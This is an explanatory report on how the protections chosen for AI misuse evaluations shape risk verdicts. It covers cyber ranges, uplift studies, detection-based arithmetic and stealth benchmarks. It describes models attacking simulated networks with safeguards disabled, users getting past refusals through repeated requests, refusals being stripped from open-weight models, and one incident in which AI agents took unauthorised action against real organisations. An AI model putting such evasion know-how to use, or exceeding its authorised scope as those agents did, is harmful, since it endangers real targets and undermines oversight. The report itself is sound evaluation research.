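# How the choice of defensive conditions in an evaluation changes conclusions about AI risk

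## What are defensive conditions, and why does every evaluation have to choose them?

AI companies and government institutes test new models to learn whether someone could use them to cause serious harm, for example to break into computer networks, defraud people or build a biological weapon. In each case, several protections stand in the attacker's way. The model may refuse to help. The target may have patched its software or may employ people who watch for intruders. A bank may hold a suspicious payment, and a company that makes DNA to order may turn down a dangerous sequence. The *defensive conditions* of a test are the protections the attacker faces during the test and how strong they are. Whoever designs the test chooses them, sometimes without saying so, and the same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the choice.

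On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI noted that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not reflect how they perform in public use. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network ran automated protection software on its machines but had no security team, and that no person or AI system responded to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre meanwhile urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

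It is hard to tell from this result alone how much of this carries over to a real company. The models could do the job when no safeguards restricted them and no defenders responded. A company might have a round-the-clock security team and face an attacker who has only the public version of the model, with its safeguards.

### Evaluations, cyber ranges and uplift studies

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do in some field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the main types used to test cyberattack capabilities in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The simplest is a list of questions with known answers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in an isolated system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

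A *cyber range* is larger than a single challenge. It is a simulated computer network on which attacks can run safely. AISI describes its own ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged in chains, so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. (Zero Energy is an exception, since its builders planted no route into it.) A range therefore tests whether a model can keep a long operation going, which a single challenge does not. Realism was another reason for building ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of the older challenges.

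In an *uplift study*, researchers assign people to two groups, usually at random, as in a drug trial. One group attempts a task with the AI, and the other attempts it without the AI, using tools such as a search engine. The *uplift* is the difference in performance between the groups.

Work at RAND, an American research organisation, shows how widely results can differ between the two kinds of test. In an earlier uplift study there, participants used 2025 chatbots on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and gained no statistically significant uplift. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, with minimal human oversight. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The targets were passive in both studies, but the second used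 newer models, which account for some of the difference, and also changed the human's role.

Developers use test results to help decide whether to release a model, release it with added protections, or restrict it. Most large developers tie that decision to thresholds they have published in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two cyber thresholds recur across companies. One is whether the model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which is the kind of question uplift studies address. The other is whether the model can carry out an attack from start to finish on its own, which is more naturally tested on a cyber range. The Forum advises against basing a decision on any single evaluation.

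Several of these thresholds already include an assumption about defences. Meta's first cyber threshold concerns the automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment protected according to best practice, for example with every patch installed and multi-factor login. A model can reach OpenAI's top level, "Critical", by devising and executing novel attacks against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. *Hardened* means configured with strong security controls, whether or not anyone is monitoring the target. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It wrote that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still unreleased at that point.

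Testing a model on a range full of unpatched machines cannot answer a question of that form, however well the model does. Even a range that its builders call hardened may not answer it, because the word has no agreed meaning. The Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on best practice in security. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, AISI watched the model take over a network with strong security controls, while the security firm Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct if the two testers had different targets in mind.

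### Two layers of defence

Protections can be divided by who runs them. *Safeguards* are protections the AI developer puts on the model or the service, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring, and access limits. *Outside defences* are protections in the world that the developer does not run. The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly the same distinction, between "technical" and "societal" safeguards.

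| Field | Example of a safeguard | Example of an outside defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The model refuses to write code that exploits a known flaw | A security team spots the intruder and disconnects the infected machine |
| Fraud | The developer closes an account that is mass-producing fake investment offers | A bank holds an unusual transfer and phones the customer |
| Biology | A filter blocks laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen | A DNA manufacturer checks the order and the customer, and declines to supply |

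The two layers fail for different reasons. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, can run it without the developer's filters and account checks, and can undo its trained refusals with some further training. None of this affects the defenses of the bank or the DNA manufacturer. A hospital that has not updated its servers for two years is exposed to every attacker, including those who use no AI, and a model's developer can do little about it. If a test weakens both layers at once, it produces a single number, and nobody can tell from it which layer would have mattered.

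### Three settings and nine combinations

For each layer, three settings are enough to sort most studies.

- **Off.** For safeguards, the tester has removed or disabled the refusals and filters. For outside defences, the target is unpatched and unwatched, and nothing checks the message, the payment or the order.
- **Weakened.** Some of the protections are working, or all of them are working at reduced strength. An attacker who has found a phrasing that gets past the refusals faces weakened safeguards. A network whose software raises alarms that nobody reads has weakened outside defences.
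- **Fully present.** The safeguards are those that an ordinary customer would meet. The outside defences are those of a well-run target, including the people who respond when something looks wrong.

Safeguards can fail even when they are "fully present". In one set of OpenAI tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests built to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse are also part of the results for the fully present setting.

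An evaluation's *defender world* is its assumption about outside defences. The defender world and the safeguards each have three settings, which combine to give the following grid.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards weakened | Safeguards fully present |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside defences off** | What could a stolen model do to an unprotected target? | What could a customer who evades some safeguards do to an unprotected target? | What could an ordinary customer do to an unprotected target? |
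| **Outside defences weakened** | What could a stolen model do to a partly protected target? | What happens when both layers partly fail? | What could an ordinary customer do to a partly protected target? |
| **Outside defences fully present** | What could a stolen model do to a well-defended target? | What could a customer who evades some safeguards do to a well-defended target? | What could an ordinary customer do to a well-defended target? |

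The corners are the easiest to interpret. At the top left nothing opposes the attacker, so a model that fails there is unlikely to succeed once defences are added. A success there does not show whether the model would succeed in the other eight cells. At the bottom right the model faces full safeguards and a well-run target. Success there would be alarming, but failure gives little reassurance about what happens if the model leaks.

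The top right corner is for a developer that wants to know whether its own safeguards are enough to protect people who have no defenses of their own. The bottom left is for a government or a bank that expects capable models to escape their developers' control sooner or later and has to decide how much to spend on its own security.

Zero Energy sits in the left column and middle row because its safeguards were off and its outside defences were partly working. Among biology studies, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) fits best in the top left. For fraud, Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) belongs near the centre.

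Some evaluations report only part of their defensive conditions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's account of tests on an Anthropic model from April 2026, lists which outside defences the cyber ranges lacked but does not mention the state of the model's safeguards, so readers have to guess whether they were active.

### Leaving defences out is also an assumption

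The top left corner, a range with no defenders, is also a choice of defensive conditions, one in which the attacker faces no consequences for activity that defenders could detect. AISI tested Mythos Preview on ranges where the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. A model that scans every machine on the network at full speed can do well under those rules, but the score doesn't measure whether an attentive security team would quickly stop it.

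This matters in practice because current models do leave signs that defenders could detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of ranges that includes defences on the machines under attack, provides some evidence of this. It describes AI agents that could alter their attack code to get past those defences but still left warning signals behind. Those signals don't lower an agent's score if nobody is there to read them, but a company that monitors them may be able to stop the attack.

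Turning every defence on is no more neutral, because it assumes that targets are well run, and many are not. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently staged simulated attacks on two organisations and got very different results because their security differed (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). No single set of defensive conditions can therefore represent every organisation, so a tester can only choose one and state it. AISI did this with Mythos Preview, limiting its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access to the network.

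An absent defence is also easier to overlook than a present one. Using a spam filter involves installing it, configuring it and writing down the version. Omitting one takes no work and leaves no trace in the set-up, so evaluators can easily forget to report the omission.

### Why testers leave defences out anyway

Testers usually have good reasons for the defensive conditions they choose, and the most obvious is cost. Sperisen and colleagues argue that cyber evaluations now need active defenders, who detect and counter attacks in progress, but note that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build.

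Tests with defenders are also hard to repeat. The same RAND researchers point out that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. A tester comparing two models needs both to face the same opposition over several attempts, but human defenders learn and get tired from one attempt to the next. AI defenders avoid some of these problems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design in which the same attacker faces the same networks with and without AI defenders, so that the difference can be attributed to the defence. The defenders' strength still depends on which model is used, so that model is another condition to report.

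Technical problems sometimes determine which defences an evaluation includes. In Zero Energy, AISI switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords because, as Zorz reports, it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The decision was not based on a judgment that real companies lack this protection.

Safety is another reason to leave outside defences out of a test. The most realistic ones are real, such as a working bank's fraud checks or a live company's security team, and testing against them means attacking them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, run with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Isolating a test prevents this, but also removes the outside world's defences. Similarly,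 when a biology study ends with a written plan, no DNA manufacturer receives an order, so screening can't stop anything.

Finally, many testers want an upper bound on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers often test a model before adding any safeguards to find this upper bound, and again afterwards to see how much the safeguards reduce what the model can do. The first result is useful for planning because it indicates what would be at stake if the safeguards failed.

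However, a test with every defence removed gives an upper bound only with respect to defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that cyber evaluations can also understate risk, for instance when a model gets stuck on something a human partner could easily have solved, or when testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. AISI likewise noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results. Such a test can therefore overstate the danger to a well-protected company while understating what a skilled attacker could do with the same model.

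## How can one capability produce opposite risk verdicts?

A short formula is enough to show how this happens. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker has the skill to carry it out and also finishes before anyone detects and stops it. The probability of success is then

P = c × (1 − d)ⁿ

Here *c* is the chance that the attacker would succeed if nobody defended the target, and *n* is the number of noisy actions in the attack. A noisy action is one that could give the attacker away, such as scanning every machine on a network. The defenders catch each noisy action with probability *d*, and a single catch ends the attack. Each action therefore escapes detection with probability 1 − d, and if detections are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.

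### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. An attacker working alone has c = 0.10 and takes 10 noisy actions. With an AI, the same attacker has c = 0.60, but the AI tries many things in quick succession and takes 20 noisy actions.

Against an undefended target, d is zero, so the second part of the formula equals 1 for any n. The AI raises the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 60%, which multiplies it by six and adds 50 percentage points.

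If the target now has defenders who catch each noisy action with a probability of 10%, the attacker working alone escapes detection with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and so succeeds about 3.5% of the time. The AI takes 20 noisy actions, so it escapes detection with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and its success rate falls to 7.3%. The AI now only about doubles the attacker's chance of success, adding less than 4 percentage points. An evaluator who tested without defenders could therefore call this AI a serious danger, while one who tested with them could call it a modest help, even though both measured correctly.

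The attacker's success rate with the AI divided by the rate without it is 6 × (1 − d)¹⁰, where 6 is the gain in skill and 10 is the number of extra noisy actions that come with the AI. When d rises above about 0.16, this ratio drops below 1, and the AI makes the attacker less likely to succeed. At d = 0.20, the attacker succeeds 1.1% of the time alone and 0.7% with the AI. An attacker who understood this would stop using the AI, or use it only for the quiet parts of the work, but a novice might not realise.

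Suppose the AI works quietly and makes only 5 noisy actions, with c still at 0.60. An undefended test would still give a 60% success rate, but against defenders with d = 0.10 the rate is now 35%, about ten times what the attacker could manage alone.

In the final case, the developer's safeguards are switched on for the noisy AI, so the attacker gets its help in one attack out of five and works alone in the other four. The success rate is one fifth of 7.3% plus four fifths of 3.5%, or about 4.2%, which is barely more than the 3.5% the attacker would achieve without AI.

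| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenders, noisy or quiet AI | 10% | 60% | 6 | +50 points |
| d = 0.10, noisy AI | 3.5% | 7.3% | 2.1 | +3.8 points |
| d = 0.20, noisy AI | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 | −0.4 points |
| d = 0.10, quiet AI | 3.5% | 35% | 10 | +32 points |
| d = 0.10, noisy AI, safeguards on | 3.5% | 4.2% | 1.2 | +0.8 points |

The "one in five" in the last row applies to a whole attack, not to a single request. This matters because people who meet a refusal can ask again. If each request had an independent 20% chance of getting through, at least one of five requests would get through 67% of the time. People do persist in practice. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. Half of the participants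 with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made them less efficient, but a refusal rate measured on single prompts would overstate how often such users go without help.

### Ratio and difference can disagree

Evaluators express uplift as either a ratio or a difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the probability of a successful attack with AI by the probability without it. Aguirre and colleagues report the difference in percentage points. On the easiest of their three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background.

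The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions. In the invented example with the quiet AI, adding defenders raises the ratio from 6 to 10 but lowers the difference from 50 points to 32. The ratio rises because the attacker working alone makes more noise than the AI does, so the defenders hurt that attacker proportionally more. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that defences make this AI more worrying, while someone who looked only at the difference would conclude the opposite.

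The difference in success rates is usually a more direct measure for estimating harm than the ratio, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successful attacks. Against defenders with d = 0.10, a thousand attempts with the noisy AI would produce about 38 more successes than a thousand without it. A ratio can look alarming only because the baseline was tiny, but a difference reported without its baseline doesn't show how much the attacker's prospects have changed. An 18-point gain makes success ten times as likely if the baseline is 2%, but less than twice as likely if it is 40%.

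A small difference can still matter a great deal if each success does enormous damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly probability that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people, causes an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if future AI passes two thresholds and nobody adds new protections. At those thresholds, the AI would enable an extra 10% of science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza, and would help produce workable attack plans. The increase is nearly sevenfold but less than one percentage point, and Righetti estimates that it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher probability.

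### Tests that run out of room

An undefended test measures c and gives no information about n. Many cyber evaluations have this gap. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting weaknesses and often overlooked evasion and avoiding detection. They argued that AI could help attackers considerably in those phases.

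The gap gets more serious as models improve, because c cannot exceed 100%. Imagine two AIs that both complete every task in an undefended test. One makes 20 noisy actions per attack and the other makes 5. Against defenders with d = 0.10, the first would succeed 12% of the time and the second 59%. If a developer turned the first AI into the second, its test score would not change.

AISI has also met this ceiling when measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. AISI capped the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each model could use. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons reliably.

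A test can also be too hard to show how much AI helps. In the RAND trial, 157 participants worked on the challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and nearly all of them failed the harder attack chains, whether or not they had AI. When both groups score close to zero, the difference between them is also close to zero, even if AI helped with part of the work. It appears to have helped in this trial, because novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, but most of them still did not finish.

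The AI agent in RAND's follow-up study solved all of those challenges, so the same tasks went from too hard to too easy. In neither case could the harder tasks be used to measure how much the AI contributed. Sperisen and colleagues think that undefended cyber ranges may soon become too easy as well. They also point out that testing only attacks leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders, which would raise d in the formula.

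Adding strong defences can push the measured success rate back to near zero. With d = 0.30, the noisy AI in the example would succeed about once in 2,000 attacks. A tester who ran it 20 times would almost certainly record 20 failures, and could not tell from them whether the AI had come close or how it would do against a target with slightly weaker defences.

### The better attacker can change

Comparisons between AI models also depend on defensive conditions. Suppose we compare the noisy AI (c = 0.60, n = 20) with a less skilled but quieter one (c = 0.40, n = 5). The noisy AI ranks higher when there is no defence, at 60% to 40%, but lower at d = 0.10, at 7% to 24%. The ranking reverses at about d = 0.027, so even a weak defence would be enough to change it.

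*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) provides some evidence on whether real models differ in this way. Dawson and Wood gave eight AI models 14 hacking tasks, each of which could be solved discreetly or recklessly. Three language models read the full log of every run and voted on whether the agent had followed good practice for staying unnoticed, which included not deleting the target's data. The agents solved the task in 68% of 771 runs but did so discreetly in only 44%. In one task, which involved setting up an outside server for the target to contact, they succeeded in 70% of runs but never discreetly.

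Some rankings reversed when only discreet solutions were counted. Kimi K3 solved the task in 92% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81%, but Opus was marginally ahead on discreet solutions, at 53.8% against 52.5%. That gap is far too small to mean much with about 100 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the task in 64% of its runs and Nemotron 3 Ultra in 47%, but Nemotron led on discreet solutions by 40% to 35%. With about 70 runs each, this could also be chance. The difference in recklessness is firmer, with 29% of Sol's runs ending in a solution that the judges considered careless, compared with 7% of Nemotron's.

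These figures don't measure d or n, because no live defender took part and the judges could see everything the agent did. Sol and Kimi K3 were also two of the three judges. Dawson and Wood did not tell the agents to be stealthy, so the results describe the models' default behavior, and an attacker who asked for stealth might get different behavior. Later tests with live defenders measure the effect of detection more directly.

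### Many targets instead of one

So far the attacker has made only one attempt. An AI can also reduce the resources each attempt takes, so that an attacker can make more of them. If P is the chance of success against one target, the chance of at least one success against k independent targets is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

Against defenders with d = 0.10, the noisy AI succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Used against 100 independent targets, it would have a 99.95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker without the AI who has time for only five targets would have about a 16% chance. The AI raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.17 to 7.3, a factor of 42, mostly because it multiplies the number of targets by 20, while the chance of success per target doubles.

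A bank assessing its own risk from one attack would look at the 7.3%, while a government counting victims across the country would look at the expected number of successes. Murray and colleagues therefore separate the change in success per attack, which they call "efficacy uplift", from the change in the number of attacks, which they call "volume uplift".

However, attackers can make only so many attempts. In the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The reasons for those estimates included a lack of infrastructure to run more attacks and the risk that more attacks would attract the police. In the invented example, "caught" means only that one attack ends. If it meant that the attacker went to prison, or that the developer closed the account, few attackers would reach a hundredth target.

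### What the independence assumption hides

The formula treats the chance of catching each noisy action as independent, but one piece of security software may apply the same rules to all 20 actions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that those rules cover this attacker's methods, in which case the software catches everything, and a 90% chance that they cover none of them. Each action still has a 10% chance of being caught, but the whole attack now escapes 90% of the time instead of 12%, and the AI's success rate is 54% instead of 7.3%. The formula can therefore badly understate the danger when defences fail together. It can also overstate the danger, because defenders who notice one odd event may start looking harder, which raises d for every action that follows.

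Targets can also fail together. If all 100 targets run the same product and an attack succeeds against either all of them or none, the chance of at least one success is only 7.3%. The expected number of successes is still 7.3, but a country would need to prepare very differently for a small chance that all 100 fail at once than for independent failures.

The outcome of a real attack can also depend on the target's defences. Cybersecurity Dive reported on an attacker who used AI tools to break into organisations around the world. The victims' only apparent common feature was a FortiGate firewall that was reachable from the internet. Amazon, which described the campaign, said the attacker abandoned well-defended targets for easier ones, so the victims were not a random sample of the organisations the attacker tried.

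### How published risk models multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is a standard method in published risk estimates. Murray and colleagues, some of them from the non-profit SaferAI, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To calculate the probability of success, they divide an attack into up to 14 steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They multiply the probabilities of these steps because the attacker has to complete every step in the scenario.

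For each step, the researchers ask for the probability that the attacker succeeds given that the attacker completed the previous step, because they do not assume that the steps are independent. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model prompted to answer as five different experts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how they combine the estimates into a distribution of overall risk.

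When an attack's chance of success is the product of the success rates of its steps, a step that attackers already complete 90% of the time leaves little room for uplift, since perfecting it would make the whole attack only 11% more likely to succeed. Raising a step from 5% to 50% makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues therefore did not ask for new estimates of steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

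Murray and colleagues' risk models have no separate term for detection like d in the formula above. They sometimes set the "defence evasion" step to 100% to avoid double-counting, because the success rates of other steps already reflect how well attackers avoid detection. This is reasonable for estimating risk under existing defences, but anyone assessing a better-defended target would have to re-estimate the affected steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how defenders might respond to AI, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. They also advise against using their figures for decisions yet.

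They assume throughout that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and suggest that a future version could include safeguards by multiplying by the probability of obtaining that access. This probability should multiply only the uplift, because an attacker whom the AI refuses still has their own skills. In the invented example, adding one fifth of the 3.8-point uplift to the original 3.5% gives the 4.2% found earlier. Multiplying the 7.3% total by one fifth would instead give 1.5%, which is less than the attacker achieves without any AI.

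Righetti's biological risk model is closer to the formula because it separates skill from detection. One factor covers success in the laboratory under ideal conditions, and another covers everything else an attacker must manage, such as getting past DNA synthesis screening and avoiding the police. One of several rough estimates of the second factor assumes four such obstacles, with a 30% chance of failing at each. The attacker's chance of overcoming all four is (1 − 0.30)⁴, or about 25%, which is (1 − d)ⁿ with d = 0.30 and n = 4. Righetti separates the two factors partly because laboratory trials may omit these obstacles, in which case their results alone would overstate attackers' chances of success.

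### Where multiplying fails

Righetti also explains that multiplying the two average success rates would give too low a result. People who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or more determined than average, so they are also more likely to clear the remaining hurdles. The calculation should therefore use the chance of clearing those hurdles among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and Righetti adjusts the estimates upward by judgement to allow for this. The same could apply to AI if the models that are best at breaking in are also best at staying hidden, though *StealthBench* found little connection between the two abilities.

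Similar objections arose in counter-terrorism long before anyone applied these methods to AI. US agencies ranked threats by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised this formula for ignoring correlations between the three factors and for assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how those opponents adapt.

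Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate the second problem with an attacker who has two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the better plan will spend the whole budget on stopping B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, the attacker will use A 40% of the time. The defender then does better by splitting the budget, which saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. Knowing in advance whether B will work also raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72%, even though neither plan has improved.

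An AI that can check with little effort which targets are vulnerable could give attackers this kind of advantage, and a test against one fixed target would not reveal it. The value of n can also change for the same AI, because an attacker who keeps getting caught can tell the AI to slow down.

Ezell and colleagues, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defend probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism but accept that it has limits, and they propose testing alternatives alongside it. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with the evidence, then choosing the defence that does best in the worst of those cases. In the invented example, a tester who did not know whether attackers could make the AI work quietly would have a range of 7.3% to 35%, and a defender following this advice would prepare for 35%.

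## What do cyber tests show when nobody is fighting back?

AISI has published results from three simulated networks where nobody responds to an attack. The first two had hardly any defences. The third, Zero Energy, had many, but no security team. Several generations of models have attacked these networks, so the results show how quickly models have improved against passive targets. They also show how models perform when a network is harder to break into but still unwatched.

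### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulation of a company's internal network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the work as exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. The planned route has 32 steps in nine stages. AISI has given two estimates of how long a human expert would need, 14 hours and 20 hours.

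The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. In the formula from the previous section, *d* was zero, so the number of noisy actions did not affect the score.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. Whoever runs the model needs money to raise the budget, but no technical skill.

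A model that uses more tokens usually takes more actions, and on a watched network each action gives defenders another chance to notice it. The 59% applies to an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, so one who has to stay hidden might gain much less from a larger budget.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 was next best, with an average of 16.

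AISI judged Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended systems. These qualifications follow from the design of the test range. The network was small, its builders had put the vulnerabilities there, and the model did not have to break in from outside. AISI also expected the model to do better with more than the 100 million tokens it was allowed.

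*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that, about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If Mythos Preview's attacks were similar, the absence of defenders made a large difference to its score.

### Cooling Tower and a newer Mythos

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant. The best models of early 2026 completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run got past the third step. Mythos Preview also failed to finish it in April, getting stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it never got far enough to be tested on that.

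Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had finished it before. It also shows that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date, even without the release of a new model.

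In April, AISI described the ranges as "weakly defended" systems, and in the later publication as "small, undefended enterprise networks". The second description is more accurate because neither range included protective software. A company that runs such software but has nobody to read the alerts is weakly defended, and we can't learn much about it from either range. AISI added that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to real-world defended systems.

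By July, more models could attack such networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a joint assessment in which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared an open-weight model with leading closed ones on a 32-step corporate network attack. It concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a small set of closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so testing it with safeguards off is close to testing it in normal use.

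### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security architecture. Zorz lists some of the network's defences. The corporate, management and research parts each have their own system of accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the computers.

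The model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and prove this by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told it the goal but gave it no hints or internet access.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. The results for all three OpenAI models are below.

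| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

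Twelve successes in twelve attempts is good evidence of reliability, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. Earlier systems were much less consistent. In June, *AgentCyberRange* reported that results varied widely from run to run and that agents struggled with the long series of steps after a first break-in. Even the newer Mythos Preview failed 4 of its 10 attempts on The Last Ones.

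AISI concluded that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help", using unintended routes. The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones.

### What was missing, and which way it pushes the result

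AISI published a long list of differences between Zero Energy and a real company. Some made the models' task easier, some made it harder, and a few could have done either.

AISI had switched the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do, though not what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Vetted security professionals fall between the two. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers them a version that refuses fewer cyber requests, while still monitoring how they use it.

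A test with no security team overstates the danger to a company that monitors its network well. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice and react. But real teams do not always notice. In CISA's simulated attacks on two organisations, the human testers gained high-level control of both networks, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). For the other organisation, a test with no security team would have been fairly realistic.

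AISI turned off, for technical reasons, a Windows feature that protects stored login details. This probably made the task easier, because the models' goal was to recover a password. How much easier depends on the route each model took, since the feature does not cover every place where a network keeps passwords.

The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them. The test therefore overstates the danger to a company that installs every update promptly. The effect may be small, because the models could not go online to look up flaws published since then, and updates do not stop attacks that use unreported flaws. Many real networks are also further out of date.

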